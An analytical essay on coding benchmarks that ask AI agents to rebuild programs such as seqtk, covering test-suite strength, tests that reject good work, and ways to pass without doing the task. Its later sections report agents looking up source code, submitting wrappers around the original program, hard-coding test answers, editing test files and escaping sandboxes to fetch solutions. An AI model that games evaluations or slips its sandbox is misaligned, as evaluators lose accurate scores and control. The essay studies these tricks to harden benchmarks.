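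Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. I think the two scores differ less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A program can pass 92% of the reference tests and still have dozens of faults. A typical mutant has one small fault and would pass about 99.7% of a suite of median size, so by this measure the mutants are much better programs than anything the agents built. Their faults are also deliberately hard to find, and an agent might well catch a larger share of ordinary programming mistakes. Still, missing almost half of the mutants' faults is a serious weakness in a test suite used to decide whether a program is completely correct.

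These results do not measure the quality of ProgramBench's own suites, because the agents in TestSuiteBench wrote their tests from a specification, whereas ProgramBench's agent had the source code, the running program and repeated coverage measurements. TestSuiteBench's mutants also cannot be used to find what ProgramBench's suites miss, because Egashira and colleagues discarded every mutant that the reference test chosen for it failed to catch. The reference suites therefore detect all the remaining mutants by construction. To find the real mutation score of a ProgramBench suite, someone would have to create faults without looking at its tests.

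In an additional experiment closer to ProgramBench's setup, Sol could also run the reference program. Its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Access to the correct outputs helped Sol avoid mistakes but hardly helped it find better inputs. This makes ProgramBench's coverage loop look worthwhile, since it at least helps the agent decide what to test next.

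### What a perfect pass would prove

Suppose a candidate program passes every test. If the tests were independent and drawn at random from all the inputs that matter, the result would put a limit on how often the program is likely to fail. The chance that a program which fails on a share p of inputs passes n such tests is again (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, we can set this probability to 5%:

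(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the median ProgramBench suite of 770 tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.4%, meaning that a program with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The bound is 1.3% for the smallest suite, which has 224 tests, and 0.02% for the largest.

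Even if the assumptions held, a 0.4% failure rate would allow four wrong results in every thousand uses. But the tests are not a random sample. ProgramBench's agent picks inputs to reach particular lines of code, so its suites probably contain far more error cases and unusual options than ordinary use does. A program that handles all of these correctly may fail much less than 0.4% of the time in practice. However, if the agent never includes accented letters in its tests, `tally` could pass them all and still get nearly every file wrong for a user who writes in French.

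The tests are not independent either. An agent often writes groups of similar tests, such as the same option run on ten slightly different files, and a fault may then affect the whole group or none of it. If the 770 tests were 77 groups of ten near-identical tests, they would provide little more information than 77 tests, and the bound would be closer to 4%.

Using several agents to write the tests would not necessarily solve this, because they tend to overlook the same things. When Egashira and colleagues combined the suites of Opus, Sol and Gemini, 41% of the mutants escaped all three, only slightly fewer than the 46% that escaped Opus alone. If each agent's misses were unrelated to the others', only about 18% should have escaped all three.

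The formula also assumes that the tests did not influence the candidate program. ProgramBench meets this condition within a run by hiding all its tests, but in MirrorCode the agent can revise its program until it passes the visible tests. So only MirrorCode's held-out tests, which are a third of the total on average, could count towards n.

Even hidden tests can miss the same cases as the agent being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the new tests for every ProgramBench task, and *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* raises the possibility that this gave Anthropic's other models a small advantage, though nobody has shown that it did. If related models tend to overlook the same kinds of input, the tests could leave out the inputs that a candidate program handles incorrectly.

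## When a good reimplementation fails the tests

Gaps in a test suite let faulty programs pass, but a suite can also fail a program that works properly. This happens mainly because the grader compares outputs too strictly or because a test checks behaviour that the agent had no reason to look for.

### What has to match

A command-line program prints results to standard output, and warnings and error messages to standard error. In MirrorCode, Epoch AI compares the text of both with what the reference program printed, so a single extra space in a warning is enough to fail a test.

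ProgramBench has no general rule of this kind. Each test has its own assertions about the output, the exit code or the files the program creates, so its strictness depends on which checks the test-writing agent wrote. In one example test that Yang and colleagues print, PHP runs a small script that lists the arguments it received. The list starts with the script's path, which includes a temporary folder that can change between runs, so the test checks only how the line ends. A test for the media converter FFmpeg is much stricter. It passes a sound file through the program and requires every byte to come out unchanged, with nothing on standard error.

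The linter has a rule against assertions that accept either of two results. The rule catches vague tests, but it also discourages the agent from accepting both answers when they are equally good.

### Differences that are not faults

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so the order in which a program adds numbers can change the last digit:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3   gives   0.6000000000000001
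0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)   gives   0.6
```

If the reference program adds from left to right and prints every digit, a candidate that adds from right to left fails an exact comparison, even though its answer is more accurate.

The order of lines causes similar trouble, as with the ties in `tally`. In some languages, the order can even change between runs. Go deliberately varies the order in which a program reads the entries in its standard table, so a candidate in Go has to sort them to get the same output every time. If a program prints today's date or describes a file as "3 days old", its output depends on when it runs. The locale, a computer's language and region settings, can change how a program sorts names and writes numbers. For example, English settings usually put "apple" before "Zebra", while plain byte order puts "Zebra" first.

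Error messages are often the most arbitrary part of the output. One of ProgramBench's easy tasks is seqtk, a small tool for processing files of DNA sequences. In Debian's *seqtk.c* for version 1.4, the `hpc` command responds to a missing file with a message that begins `[E::stk_hpc]`, where `stk_hpc` is the name of a function inside the original program. The help text for the same command misspells "homopolymer" in the phrase "homopolyer-compressed sequence". A grader that required identical text would fail a reimplementation that left out the function name or corrected the spelling.

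One way benchmark builders deal with such differences is to run the tests repeatedly on the reference program, as ProgramBench does. This takes little effort and no human judgement, but it can miss a test that fails only occasionally. If the reference program passes a test 95% of the time, it will pass five runs in a row with probability 0.95^5, or 77%. With ten such tests, the reference program would pass them all only about 60% of the time. Something like this may happen in ProgramBench, as bencalvert04, who adapted the benchmark for another framework, expects the original programs to average below a perfect score there, partly because of unstable tests.

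Repeated runs also can't reveal behaviour that is arbitrary but stable, such as the order of ties in `tally`, or behaviour that depends on the date if all the runs happen on the same day. Yang and colleagues regard date formats and locale as properties of the environment, which their containers keep the same for everyone. This works for the locale, but a container normally uses its host machine's clock, so a test that depends on today's date also needs a fixed clock.

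Another remedy is normalisation, in which the grader edits both outputs before comparing them, for example by rounding all numbers to six digits or replacing every date with the same placeholder. Someone has to decide, for each program, which differences are harmless, and a wrong decision hides real faults. With placeholder dates, a program that always printed 1 January 1970 would pass. Yang and colleagues avoid such decisions, giving the example of a calculation's eighth decimal place, which makes no difference in many applications but matters for the path of a satellite.

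A builder can also exclude the awkward tests, or whole programs, as Epoch AI did when it vetted MirrorCode's targets. This is the safest way to avoid unfair failures, but it leaves the excluded behaviour unchecked and biases the benchmark towards tidy, well-specified software. A high score is then weaker evidence that an agent could replace an old program full of special cases, which may be the kind a company wants to replace.

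Yang and colleagues looked for tasks that a good reimplementation might fail because the output could depend on floating-point precision, the order of an internal table, or the rounding of positions on a character grid. They found five among the 200: the calculator eva, the molecular simulator gromacs, the plotting tool jplot, and the geographic tools PROJ and gdal. They inspected the tests for these five and found none that relied on such details.

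Five seems low for a benchmark that includes DuckDB and SQLite, since both databases calculate averages and often return rows in an undefined order. The tests for those programs may well avoid the problem too, but Yang and colleagues report inspecting only the five. Their list of risks also leaves out error wording, which they treat as part of the behaviour to reproduce.

### Copying the original's bugs

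The seqtk command `kfreq` counts how often a short DNA pattern occurs in each sequence, including versions that differ from it in one letter. DNA has two strands, and the command prints a plus or a minus for the strand with more matches. It prints a minus for a tie, even when neither strand has any matches. This looks like an accident of how the programmer wrote the comparison. A reimplementation that printed a dot for "no match" would fail the tests, although its output would arguably be better.

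`kfreq` also crashes if the pattern contains a letter other than A, C, G or T, because a built-in check stops the program. In an ordinary Linux build, the error message includes the source file's name and the line number of the check.

A reasonable argument for copying all of this is that people write scripts that depend on a program's output, including its mistakes, and a replacement that silently corrects those mistakes can break the scripts. For example, a laboratory's script might read the strand column of `kfreq` and accept only a plus or a minus. Exact copying also means the benchmark builder doesn't have to decide what is a bug, which is partly why Yang and colleagues chose it.

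The argument against requiring a reimplementation to copy the original's bugs is that this takes a lot of work and has little to do with building good software. An engineer who attempted MirrorCode tasks to provide a human baseline described the work in an online discussion of ProgramBench. Most programs are buggy, the engineer wrote, so a faithful copy requires understanding what the original was meant to do, finding exactly what causes each bug, and reproducing it. For a couple of the less polished programs, the engineer had to break up clean code and build a "monstrosity" that gave the same values as the original. Floating-point differences and the system's language settings caused further mismatches.

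The engineer usually looked for edge cases with Hypothesis, a tool that automatically generates large numbers of test inputs. This helped a lot, but the engineer did not recall ever getting a perfect final score. This is one person's account, with no count of tasks or hours, and the engineer also mentions that much of the work on MirrorCode was weeding out unfair programs. Still, the account is useful evidence that a competent programmer can understand a program well and fail to copy it exactly.

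Quirks in the original program can also make ProgramBench a weaker test of software design. If matching a quirk requires a worse structure, the agent with the cleaner design can get the lower score.

Exact copying is hard even for simple programs. When someone described `cal`, which prints a calendar, as a routine exercise, one of MirrorCode's developers offered to bet that an average computer science undergraduate could not write a version that passed all 1,365 of its tests after three days of full-time work without AI. The other person replied that three days was an unreasonable limit and that students should have as long as they needed. Both could be right, since writing a good calendar program is easier than finding every detail of an existing one.

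### The dispute over hidden commands

In the cases so far, the agent could see the behaviour it had to copy. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that some of ProgramBench's tests check behaviour that an agent would never come across. It starts with an extreme case, a program with a backdoor that behaves normally until someone types one particular string. An agent could in theory find the string by trying every possible one, but this would have little to do with intelligence.

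The post claims that something similar happens with seqtk. It says the tests use two subcommands, which it calls `hrum` and `kfreq`, that the documents given to the agent don't mention. It also says the agent that wrote the tests knew the subcommands were undocumented.

Debian's copy of the source code supports part of this claim. The first command is actually called `hrun`, and typing `hrum` gives an unrecognised command error. The program accepts both `hrun` and `kfreq`, but its help text lists only 22 other commands, so an agent that tried every command listed there would find neither. The source code can't show whether ProgramBench's tests use them, so the post is the only evidence for that part of the claim.

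Yang and colleagues, however, report that their audit of all 200 tasks found "zero tests" that use options or subcommands missing from the program's documentation. If the post is right about the tests, the audit missed such tests in at least one task, unless the two commands appear in the supplied documents outside the help text.

The two sides disagree less about principles than the post's title suggests. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent that fails to try an unusual combination of options has not explored enough, and that such exploration is a legitimate part of the challenge. But they make an exception for functions that no document, help text or ordinary exploration would reveal. They write that testing such a function would penalise models for missing something they could never observe, and might encourage them to try inputs at random. By this standard, tests of `hrun` and `kfreq`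 would be unfair. The two sides still disagree about whether such tests exist and how many there are.

Yang and colleagues' more general defence is that the agent can run the same command as any test. This shows that some input reveals the behaviour, but not that the documents, the help text or knowledge of the field would give the agent a reason to try that input.

An agent could even find seqtk's commands by brute force. There are about 12.4 million possible names of up to five lower-case letters. If each attempt takes two milliseconds and the agent uses all 20 of the processors it gets in ProgramBench, it can try them all in about 20 minutes, within the six-hour limit. Once it finds `kfreq`, running the command without arguments prints a line explaining how to use it. So the task isn't impossible, but a test that rewards this search measures a willingness to guess names. The search also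 quickly becomes impractical as names get longer. Trying every eight-letter name at the same speed would take about eight months.

Checking for undocumented commands doesn't settle every question of fairness, because a documented command can have undocumented behaviour. The help text for seqtk's `rename` says only that it renames sequences. The source code shows that it gives two neighbouring sequences the same number if their names differ only in endings such as "/1" and "/2". A biologist might well test this, because DNA sequencing machines often produce pairs of sequences with such names, but a programmer without that background probably wouldn't. So whether the behaviour is reasonably findable depends on who is looking, and the post acknowledges that there may be no definition that everyone accepts.

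FFmpeg raises the same question on a much larger scale. A user on the forum Hacker News downloaded its ProgramBench container and reported that the documentation was little more than a short file pointing to the full documentation online, which the agent can't reach. The agent can still learn the names of many options and formats from FFmpeg's extensive built-in help. But the help text doesn't contain the rules for decoding a video format, which can fill hundreds of pages. An agent would have to work them out from examples or remember them from training.

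Another commenter, on LessWrong, claims that about 25 of ProgramBench's programs, or one in eight, can't reasonably be worked out from access to the executable. The commenter doesn't list the programs or explain the count. They say that the grader sometimes checks a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and sometimes uses a "golden", which usually means a stored copy of the expected output.

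Neither method is unfair in itself. The FFmpeg test described above uses a hash to check that a sound file has not changed, and any correct program can pass it. But the same data can be compressed in many valid ways, so a test that required a compressed file to have the same hash as the original program's would reject a program whose files other tools could open. ProgramBench includes several compression tools, so the claim is plausible, but it remains unproven without a list of programs.

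At least one task can be completed, which disproves the post's title if it is taken literally. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2*, an interview with John Yang, reports that every leading model scored 0% at launch and that GPT-5.5 later solved the first task, cmatrix. This doesn't change the result for seqtk, where a candidate that lacked two tested commands could not get a perfect score however good the rest of it was.

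### Showing the agent some of the tests

In MirrorCode, Epoch AI deals with hidden requirements by giving the agent example tests that show which parts of the program it must rebuild. If seqtk were a MirrorCode task and one of the visible tests used `hrun`, the agent would learn the command's name from that test. It could then study the command by running the reference program with other inputs.

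Epoch AI holds out 34% of the tests on average, so some features may still appear only in hidden tests. If the split were random, a feature with one test would have a 34% chance of being hidden. That chance would fall to about 4% (0.34^3) for a feature with three tests and below 0.5% for one with five. So the method works well for whole commands, which usually have several tests, but less well for a rare special case with only one.

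Example tests also don't include the rule behind a quirk. An agent might see from a visible test that `kfreq` prints a minus when there are no matches, but it would still have to work out that `kfreq` does the same in every tie. This is why Epoch AI also needed to vet the programs.

Epoch AI describes the resulting tasks as difficult but fair. One of MirrorCode's developers suspected that ProgramBench's much lower scores came from unfair tasks, a failure to get the best performance out of the models, or both. The same developer acknowledged that the manual work done for MirrorCode's few dozen programs would have taken huge resources for 200 programs. ProgramBench could still adopt part of the solution with little effort. A script could search the documents and help text for every subcommand and option that a test uses, and flag the tests where it finds no match. For seqtk's help text, this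 would catch both `hrun` and `kfreq`.

### The same problem in SWE-bench

Tests that reject good work are also common in benchmarks where agents repair or extend existing software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious flaws in many of the 138 problems it audited, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem in the audit. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to have few tests that reject good work, because software engineers had selected its 500 problems from 1,699, with three experts reviewing each one.

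They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. A task for the mathematics library sympy describes one fault, but its tests cover three.

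The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, and the audit didn't examine the others. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. But as models improve, flawed problems make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so they matter most when researchers compare the best models.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. A separate group of engineers counted 249. In one task, the instructions show a line of text that begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two.

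Models can still pass some "broken" tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that they accept incomplete solutions. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Reimplementation benchmarks avoid some of these flaws. Their tests don't import functions by name, and an agent that is unsure whether a line begins with one space or two can run the reference program to check. The sympy problem is harder to avoid, because a test suite can cover behavior the agent has no reason to examine. The tests of `hrun` and `kfreq` described in the LessWrong post would be an example.

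Such tests also favour models that remember the original software. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that wasn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from later development of the web framework Django. Similarly, a model that remembered seqtk's source code could implement `hrun` without having to discover it.

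## Ways to pass without reimplementing anything

A behavioural test checks what a program prints, not where the program came from. An agent can therefore pass without rebuilding anything if it finds the original source code, submits the original executable in disguise, stores the test answers, or changes how the grader works. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides cheating in evaluations into solution contamination, where the agent uses information it wasn't supposed to have, and grader gaming, where it gets a high score from the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

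### Finding the original source

The reference programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode are open source, so anyone with an internet connection can download their code. In an early trial of ProgramBench, before Yang and colleagues added any restrictions, Claude Opus 4.5 had to rebuild tui-journal, a diary program for the terminal. It worked out which project the executable came from and downloaded the source code from GitHub, and then needed only a script to compile it.

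A submission compiled from a copy of the original program's source code gives the right output on every test, including tests of undocumented commands and accidental quirks, so stricter tests would only increase its lead over honest attempts. The evidence of copying is in the code and the record of the agent's commands, which behavioural tests don't check.

The remedy is to remove the source code from everywhere the agent can reach. Yang and colleagues use a fresh container, erase the version history and block internet access. Epoch AI also blocks internet access in MirrorCode. Giving the agent execute-only access to the program prevents it from using a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs source code from an executable, because the decompiler has to read the file. This works only if the agent lacks administrator rights, since an administrator can normally read any file.

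Results from bug-fixing benchmarks show how often agents copy an existing solution when they can find one. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model. An auditing agent read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out, mostly from the public web. When Cursor hid the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

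The attempts that retrieved a fix account for about 55 of the original 87 percentage points, but closing the routes lowered the score by only 14. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, although it may have remembered some fixes from training. The share of runs that involve cheating can therefore be much larger than the effect of cheating on the score. Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, so its results call for some caution, but its own model's score fell even more, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

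Closing one route may also reveal others. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside describes a suspicious jump in its own model's SWE-bench Pro score. The agent had found the reference solution in the version history. After removing the history, Poolside's staff found several more layers of cheating and concluded that repairs to the benchmark alone could not stop the deepest ones.

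### ProgramBench with the internet on

Yang and colleagues first tried allowing internet access and detecting cheating afterwards. They gave four models unrestricted access and told them that cheating was not allowed. Nine model judges then independently reviewed the commands from each run for source code lookup and wrappers around the original executable. The judges were three copies each of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, since judges from a single family might share a bias. A run counted as cheating if at least five of the nine found a violation.

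The panel flagged 36% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% by Claude Opus 4.6, 20% by Gemini 3 Flash and 1% by GPT-5 mini. For the first three models, looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the violations. Some agents copied the project's repository, and others got the code through a package manager, a tool that downloads and installs software.

The 1% for GPT-5 mini is weak evidence that it follows rules better. In the main experiment, without internet access, it averaged 15 model calls per task, compared with 475 for Sonnet 4.6. An agent that submits so early has little opportunity to look for the source code.

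The judges often disagreed. For the three models with high rates, their votes were split on 40% to 57% of tasks. But a split vote can mean one dissenter or a 5–4 decision, so Yang and colleagues also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of judges who agree, averaged over all runs. Nine judges form 36 pairs. All 36 agree in a unanimous vote, 28 in an 8–1 vote, and 16 in a 5–4 vote. Pₑ is the share of pairs that would agree if the judges voted at random but reported violations as often overall as they actually did. Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance.

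Suppose 20% of all votes report a violation, which is close to the average share of runs that the panel flagged. Two random votes would then match with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Kappa was 0.57 over the 786 runs that the judges reviewed, so the share of pairs that agree would be about 0.68 + 0.57 × 0.32 = 0.86. Most of that agreement would occur by chance. Yang and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate.

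Kappa ranged from 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.16 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's low value is misleading because the judges disagreed on only about 16% of its tasks, fewer than for any other model. They hardly ever reported a violation, so random votes at that rate would also have matched almost every time, which left little room to do better than chance. The results for Opus 4.6 are more worrying because the judges were split on 57% of its tasks, often fairly evenly. Yang and colleagues suggest that it cheated in subtler ways.

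Agreement doesn't show that the judges were right, either. If all nine missed the same trick, they would agree perfectly.

### Reading a library or copying a solution

Some of the disagreement came from the rules, and better judges might not have avoided it. While rebuilding handlr, a Rust program that manages which application opens each type of file, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of several libraries in a local store of downloaded packages. Five of the nine judges classed this as source code lookup, so the run counted as cheating. The other four considered it legitimate because the libraries came from third parties and the agent had not opened handlr's own code.

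Both views are reasonable. Many Rust programs use one of the libraries, clap, to interpret command-line options, and programmers often look inside such a library to see how it works. Another, xdg-mime, identifies file types, which is a central part of handlr's job, so if the agent copied code from xdg-mime, it copied part of the solution. However, a developer would normally install xdg-mime and call its functions, which involves writing even less code, and it is odd to allow that but forbid reading its source.

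Whether to allow either depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure, so adding more judges can't settle it. Using xdg-mime is good engineering if the benchmark measures the ability to build working software from available parts. But if the agent is supposed to work out a program's behaviour from experiments, the library supplies part of the answer.

The panel ruled against the agent that read other people's libraries, but it cleared Sonnet 4.6 in a similar case. To rebuild codesnap, Sonnet 4.6 read public documentation pages for the project's own published package. Four judges called this source code lookup, but five compared it to consulting a manual.

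The agents were also unsure what the rules allowed. On the FFmpeg task, Sonnet 4.6's reasoning included doubts about whether it was permitted to download a library that happened to be in the same repository as FFmpeg's source code.

Yang and colleagues eventually cut off internet access because they could neither write a clear rule about which downloads were acceptable nor enforce one reliably. When they prohibited specific behaviour, the more capable models found other ways to get the source code, such as downloading it as a dependency instead of taking it from GitHub. The instructions still list the prohibited methods and threaten to publish cheating runs on an online "wall of shame", mainly so that agents don't waste steps on methods that can't work.

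Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of varied tasks in a command shell, kept the internet open instead. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* announced that an agent would review every passing attempt in a submission. Submitters can challenge the agent's decisions. Reviewing only passing attempts takes less work than reviewing every run, and appeals can correct some mistakes. Open internet access also suits a benchmark where looking things up is often part of the work. The risk of cheating is greater in a reimplementation benchmark, because a full solution to every task is available for download.

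*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several methods of detecting cheating with human review and found a model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. But cases such as handlr are ambiguous even when it is clear exactly what the agent did.

Benchmark builders can't assume that an agent without an official internet connection will stay offline. In July 2026, as Clark recounts, two OpenAI models broke out of the company's research environment during a test of their hacking abilities. They then took solutions to the test from the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, so this was not a typical coding evaluation.

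### Wrapping the original program

A wrapper is a small program that passes each command to another program and returns the result. A wrapper around the reference program needs only a few lines of code and reproduces all of its behavior, including the order of ties in `tally` and the spelling mistake in seqtk's help text. Output comparison can't detect it because the outputs come from the original. Yang and colleagues occasionally saw agents submit wrappers in early trials.

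The simplest way to catch a wrapper that calls the original program is to grade the agent's code where the original isn't available. For MirrorCode, Epoch AI copies the code into a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original, so a wrapper fails because it has nothing to call.

Yang and colleagues instead delete every file whose hash matches that of the original executable before they run the tests. Changing even one byte changes the hash, so this removes only exact copies. Execute-only access largely offsets this weakness, because an agent that can't read the executable can't make an altered copy. Still, Epoch AI's method is more robust because it doesn't depend on recognising the original among the agent's files.

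Neither method necessarily removes other copies of the same software. Python, for example, normally comes with a module that contains the SQLite database engine. A candidate for ProgramBench's SQLite task could be a thin Python wrapper that leaves all the database work to this engine. ProgramBench's rules forbid relying on any ready-made version of the tool, but the hash check would not detect this one because the module is a different file from the reference executable, so someone would have to inspect the code. ProgramBench allows for this by counting a task as resolved only if the candidate passes every test and the run has no cheating flag.

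### Storing the answers

If an agent can see a test's input and correct output, it can write a program that recognises the input and prints the stored output, giving the same result on that test as a real computation. This is cheating when the program is supposed to calculate the result. Some text does have to be stored, such as the help message in a legitimate version of `tally`.

ProgramBench hides all its tests, so the agent has no test answers to store. MirrorCode relies on its held-out tests, which average 34% of the total.

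Suppose a task has 1,000 tests, of which 340 are hidden. A program that only stores the answers to the 660 visible tests will pass about 66% of the total. It might pass a few hidden tests by luck, such as one that expects the same error message as a visible test. But it won't pass all 340, so it gets no credit under MirrorCode's all-or-nothing rule. If the benchmark reported the average share of tests passed, the same program would score about 66% despite reimplementing nothing, possibly more than a real but unfinished reimplementation.

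An agent could also write a real program and store answers only for the visible tests the program fails. Suppose the program fails three of the 1,000 tests, each because of a different fault. If the builder chose the hidden tests at random, the probability that all three failures are among the visible tests is 0.66³, or about 29%. In that case, the agent could get a full solve by storing three answers, though the program would still fail on slightly different inputs. With ten such failures, the probability falls to 1.6%. Hidden tests therefore reliably catch an agent that memorises everything, but can miss one that has nearly finished and patches the last few errors.

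CAISI found that o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by removing existing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests. It found no examples from the four other models it examined, but warns that its search may have missed some.

Hidden tests may catch more cheating if they differ in kind from the visible ones. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark from Weco AI, each visible test checks a single feature, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might sort, filter and join tables separately, and a hidden test might require all three at once. *SpecBench* measures cheating by how much the agent's pass rate drops from the visible tests to the hidden ones. A program full of stored answers would have a large drop. A genuine implementation could too, if its features work separately but fail together, so a large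 drop is a reason to inspect the code but doesn't prove cheating.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues held out a random 30% of the tests for each programming problem, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agents. These hidden tests improved the detection of cheating only minimally. This is not a strong objection to MirrorCode's design, because Epoch AI only needs hidden tests to stop a program with stored answers from getting credit, not to identify who cheated. MirrorCode's programs also have hundreds or thousands of tests each, so even a third of them is usually far more than ten.

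Hidden tests are useful only while agents can't see them. Jain describes one agent that found a copy of SWE-bench online with the hidden tests and correct fixes. Another obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the expected error text. ProgramBench's test files and most of MirrorCode's programs are public, so blocking internet access during a run helps protect both the tests and the source code.

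### Interfering with the grader

An agent can also leave its program unfinished and change what counts as a pass. It might alter the expected outputs or make the testing software skip failures.

CAISI found that several models edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini most often. The edits didn't raise their scores, because the scoring system restores the original test files before grading. More generally, CAISI observed many more attempts at cheating than successes. A well-protected grader can thus produce accurate scores even when agents try to cheat, but the scores alone don't show how often they tried.

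Epoch AI keeps grading away from the agent. It runs the submitted program in the separate scoring sandbox, logs what it prints, and checks whether this text is identical to the original program's output. An agent may damage the visible tests or the testing tool in its own sandbox, but those changes don't affect the grader. The submitted program could still misbehave while it runs during grading, but if the expected outputs and the comparison are outside the scoring sandbox, it can influence the score only through the text it prints.

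### What a red-team trial can show

Epoch AI also tested these defences in a red-team trial, explicitly instructing agents to score highly by getting around the normal evaluation. No agent succeeded with the current scaffold.

This is better evidence than a set of ordinary runs with no detected cheating, since agents in ordinary runs may not have tried to cheat. It also tests the defences in combination. A grading sandbox may contain a forgotten file with the answers even if its design looks secure, and an agent searching for such mistakes has a good chance of finding it. CAISI discovered such a leak when agents found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

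But a trial can't prove that cheating is impossible. By the same 3/n rule as for a program that passes every test, 30 independent failures would still be compatible with a success rate of 10%, and 300 with a rate of 1%. Attempts by the same model are also unlikely to be independent, because it will tend to try the same ideas. Even a hundred failures may be weak evidence about whether a route the model never considered would work.

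A newer model may consider a shortcut that earlier models did not. When Cursor blocked access to known fixes on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point, while the later Opus 4.8's score fell by 14. A red-team result therefore applies mainly to the models tested, and benchmark builders should repeat the trial when they evaluate stronger ones.

More time also gives an agent more opportunity to find a workaround. Clark describes an internal OpenAI model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub. MirrorCode's leaderboard gives each attempt up to seven days and 10 billion tokens, so a short trial would be weak evidence of what an agent might find.

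An agent told to cheat may also fail because it didn't try hard. Developers train models not to cheat, so a model might refuse the instruction or follow it with little effort, yet look for a shortcut on its own when it gets stuck on a real task. The trial would be more convincing if the same agents could break a deliberately weakened version of the environment, since this would show that they were willing and able to exploit a hole when there was one.

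Even a perfect sandbox can't stop an agent from reproducing source code it memorized in training, because the agent doesn't need access to anything outside the sandbox to do so.

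## Programs the model saw in training

Researchers call it contamination when a benchmark's programs or answers appear in a model's training data. If the data included a program's source code, the model may be able to reproduce parts of it from memory, even without internet access.

Reimplementation benchmarks are especially likely to use programs from a model's training data, because they need existing programs and open-source ones are the easiest to get. Developers train language models on large collections of public code, in which popular projects often appear many times. ProgramBench's repositories have a median of 2,124 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) and a median age of 7.9 years, so most were public long before developers trained the models now attempting the tasks. Epoch AI also thinks it likely that the source code of MirrorCode's programs was in models' training data.

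An agent can often tell which program it is rebuilding, since the help text usually contains the name. ProgramBench's instructions tell an agent that recognises the program to work "from behavioral observation alone". Nobody can enforce this rule, because although a judge can check whether an agent downloaded something, writing remembered code takes the same commands as writing new code.

### What a model might remember

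A model that has to rebuild seqtk, the tool for DNA sequences, could draw on three kinds of memory.

- **The source text.** If the model writes out `seqtk.c` from memory, the candidate passes for the same reason a downloaded copy would. This invalidates the score, because it is no evidence that the agent could build a program it had never seen.
- **The program's behaviour.** The model may have read the manual or questions from users. This mostly doesn't matter, because the agent gets the documents anyway and can run the program. But a model that remembers the undocumented command `hrun` doesn't have to discover it. The score then overstates how well the agent explores, although the agent still has to write the code.
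- **General knowledge.** The model may know how DNA files are laid out and what biologists do with them. This doesn't invalidate the score. A human engineer would use the same knowledge, and it would also help with an unfamiliar program.

A model can also remember how a piece of code works without remembering its text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared open models before and after training on particular functions. Both versions of a model completed each function from its opening line and the code before it, and a coding agent ran the completions on about ten inputs. A function counted as functionally memorised if the later version's code matched the original's behaviour on at least 80% of the inputs but shared little of its text, and the earlier version's code did not match that behaviour.

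This happened for 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, which the researchers had selected for containing meaningful logic. Comparing the text missed over 90% of the functions that the behavioural comparison flagged. Leading models may well memorise more, since the largest model tested had only 32 billion parameters and memorised 20% to 70% more than a 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. For a benchmark, remembering the logic is almost as bad as reciting the source code, since the model doesn't have to work out the logic for itself.

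### MirrorCode's memorisation screen

Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's target programs for evidence that models had memorised them. AI systems rebuilt several programs that passed the screen, but failed to rebuild others for which it found evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI infers that memorisation did not dominate the results, but says it may have contributed.

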